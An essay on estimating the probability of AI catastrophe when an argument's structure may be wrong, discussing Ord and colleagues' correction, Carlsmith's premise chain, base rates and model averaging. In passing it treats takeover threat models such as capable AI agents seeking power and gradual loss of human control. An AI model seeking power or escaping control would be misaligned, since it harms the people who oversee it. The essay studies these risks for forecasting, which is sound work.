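*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a more extreme case from physics. In a talk at Oxford, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster, though physicists had published no figure. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the physics is wrong in some relevant way, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it is. The risk is then one in a trillion, which may still be small enough to ignore but is 10²⁸ times the figure in the talk.

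### Where the figure for the unsound case comes from

The 10% was an invention, and Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate. There are four obvious candidates.

A forecaster could use their direct estimate as the probability of catastrophe if the chain is unsound, assuming they would return to that estimate if the chain proved worthless. But a direct estimate is supposed to be the overall probability of catastrophe, covering both the case where the chain is sound and the case where it isn't. Suppose the direct estimate is 20%, while the chain gives 5% and is 80% likely to be sound. Using 20% for the unsound case gives a total of 8%. If the forecaster believes the total is 20%, the figure for the unsound case has to be 80%, because 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%. A forecaster who finds 80% absurd should lower their direct estimate or trust the chain less.

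The median of a survey draws on more people, but it helps only if they don't all share the chain's mistake. The software model discussed at the workshop gives a median of 9.15% for the reviewers of Carlsmith's report. Those reviewers were assigning probabilities to his premises, so they would share any error in his structure. The figure also depends on whose answers one includes and how one combines them, since more than half of the twelve published totals are below 5%, which puts their median below 5% too.

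A second chain, built differently, is more useful if it still holds when the first fails, as Giddings and Mangano's later arguments were meant to. One could set a list of what survival requires beside Carlsmith's list of what catastrophe requires. But if both lists assume that capable agents tend to seek power, a mistake about that would undermine both.

A base rate assumes that AI belongs with some set of past cases. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* considers five such sets, which suggest different levels of risk. New species have often displaced old ones, which suggests that creating something cleverer than people is very risky. Past predictions of human extinction have all failed, which suggests a low risk. This second record is less reassuring than it looks, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave about the Earth: nobody would be alive to count a prediction that came true.

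### The objection that this is still a guess

People build chains to avoid guessing at the whole outcome, but the second term reintroduces such a guess. In the 0.4% example, that guess accounts for 86% of the answer, so a critic could fairly question whether the ten steps are useful.

In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad makes a related complaint about arguments that even a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enough to matter. He says that giving a strong and implausible claim a probability like that requires extensive argument, not "manufactured probabilities". His complaint applies to the 10% above, which was chosen without such argument.

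The best reply is that leaving out the second term is also a guess. Someone who reports 0.4% as the whole answer assumes either that the chain is certainly sound or that the probability would still be 0.4% if it weren't. No argument supports either assumption. Writing the term down at least lets readers see how much the total depends on it. For a product like Carlsmith's, most of the total still comes from the chain. The chain behind the 0.4% supports the conclusion that transformative AI by 2043 is very unlikely if the structure is right, but not much more.

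This reply doesn't justify any particular figure. Ord and colleagues discuss the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They answer that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Researchers have described mechanisms for an AI catastrophe, so the risks don't cancel in the same way, but the size of the second term still has to be justified.

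They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their correction is a mistake, the one-in-a-billion risk rises to about one in ten million, a hundredfold increase. This defence of the correction is weaker for AI chains, because their steps seldom multiply to such a small probability. With the same 90% chance of a mistake, the 0.4% estimate rises only to 0.6%.

### Extra branches and several chains

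Some forecasters handle doubt about the structure of their estimates by adding an explicit branch for other routes to catastrophe, as Sienicki and Sienicki do for gradual loss of control. Carlsmith adds a percentage point or two for the same purpose, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled". A branch is easier to argue about than a general allowance for error because it describes something that could happen. But it corrects only for missing routes, so it can only raise the total. It can't correct a chain of steps that ignores the chance of solving alignment in time.

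Another practice is to build several chains and average them. The software model comes from a project called Modelling Transformative AI Risk, which aims to combine rival models using weights that users choose. So far it contains one detailed chain, Carlsmith's, which it combines with broad "outside view" considerations such as the base rates above. Workshop participants recommended weighting the two equally, which gives the outside view more weight than the model's default did. If the chain gives 9% and the outside view suggests 1%, equal weights produce 5%, while weighting the chain three to one produces 7%.

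The averaging formula is the same as Ord and colleagues', with each model weighted by the probability that it is the right one, so the average is an arithmetic mean. Averaging helps only to the extent that the models differ, and three chains by people who have all read Carlsmith may be little better than one.

### Whether doubt raises or lowers the estimate

Doubt about an argument's structure moves the overall probability toward the figure that would apply if the argument were unsound. Ord and colleagues could ignore the possibility that this would lower an estimate, because they were writing about risks so small that almost any other figure would be higher. Estimates of AI risk range from near zero to near certainty, so the same doubt should make confident optimists more worried and confident pessimists less so.

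Which way to adjust the estimate may also depend on which fault seems most likely. Missing routes and unnecessary steps make the estimated probability of catastrophe too low, while overlooking how people respond to danger makes it too high. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* calls this second error sleepwalk bias. A warning usually means that something will happen unless people act, so reading it as a forecast is too pessimistic. For example, the Cold War rivals could have destroyed each other but didn't.

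Carlsmith adjusted his estimate down because of two doubts of this general kind. He mostly talks to people who already worry about AI, and his argument describes "a very specific way things could go". He thinks people can forecast some things decades ahead, such as whether the economy will be bigger or the climate hotter. But he suspects visions of the future like his are generally wrong, often in ways nobody discussing them had considered.

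Carlsmith has already tried to include both doubts in his six figures, so a reader who discounts his 5% for the same reasons would be counting them twice. The doubt about detailed visions doesn't clearly favour safety either. If the future differs from his picture in a way nobody has considered, humanity might avoid the catastrophe he describes or meet one that his premises leave out. He did say he would be much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one of the premises was false. That suggests he would put the figure for the unsound case fairly low, while Soares, who thinks survival is what needs explaining, would presumably put it high.
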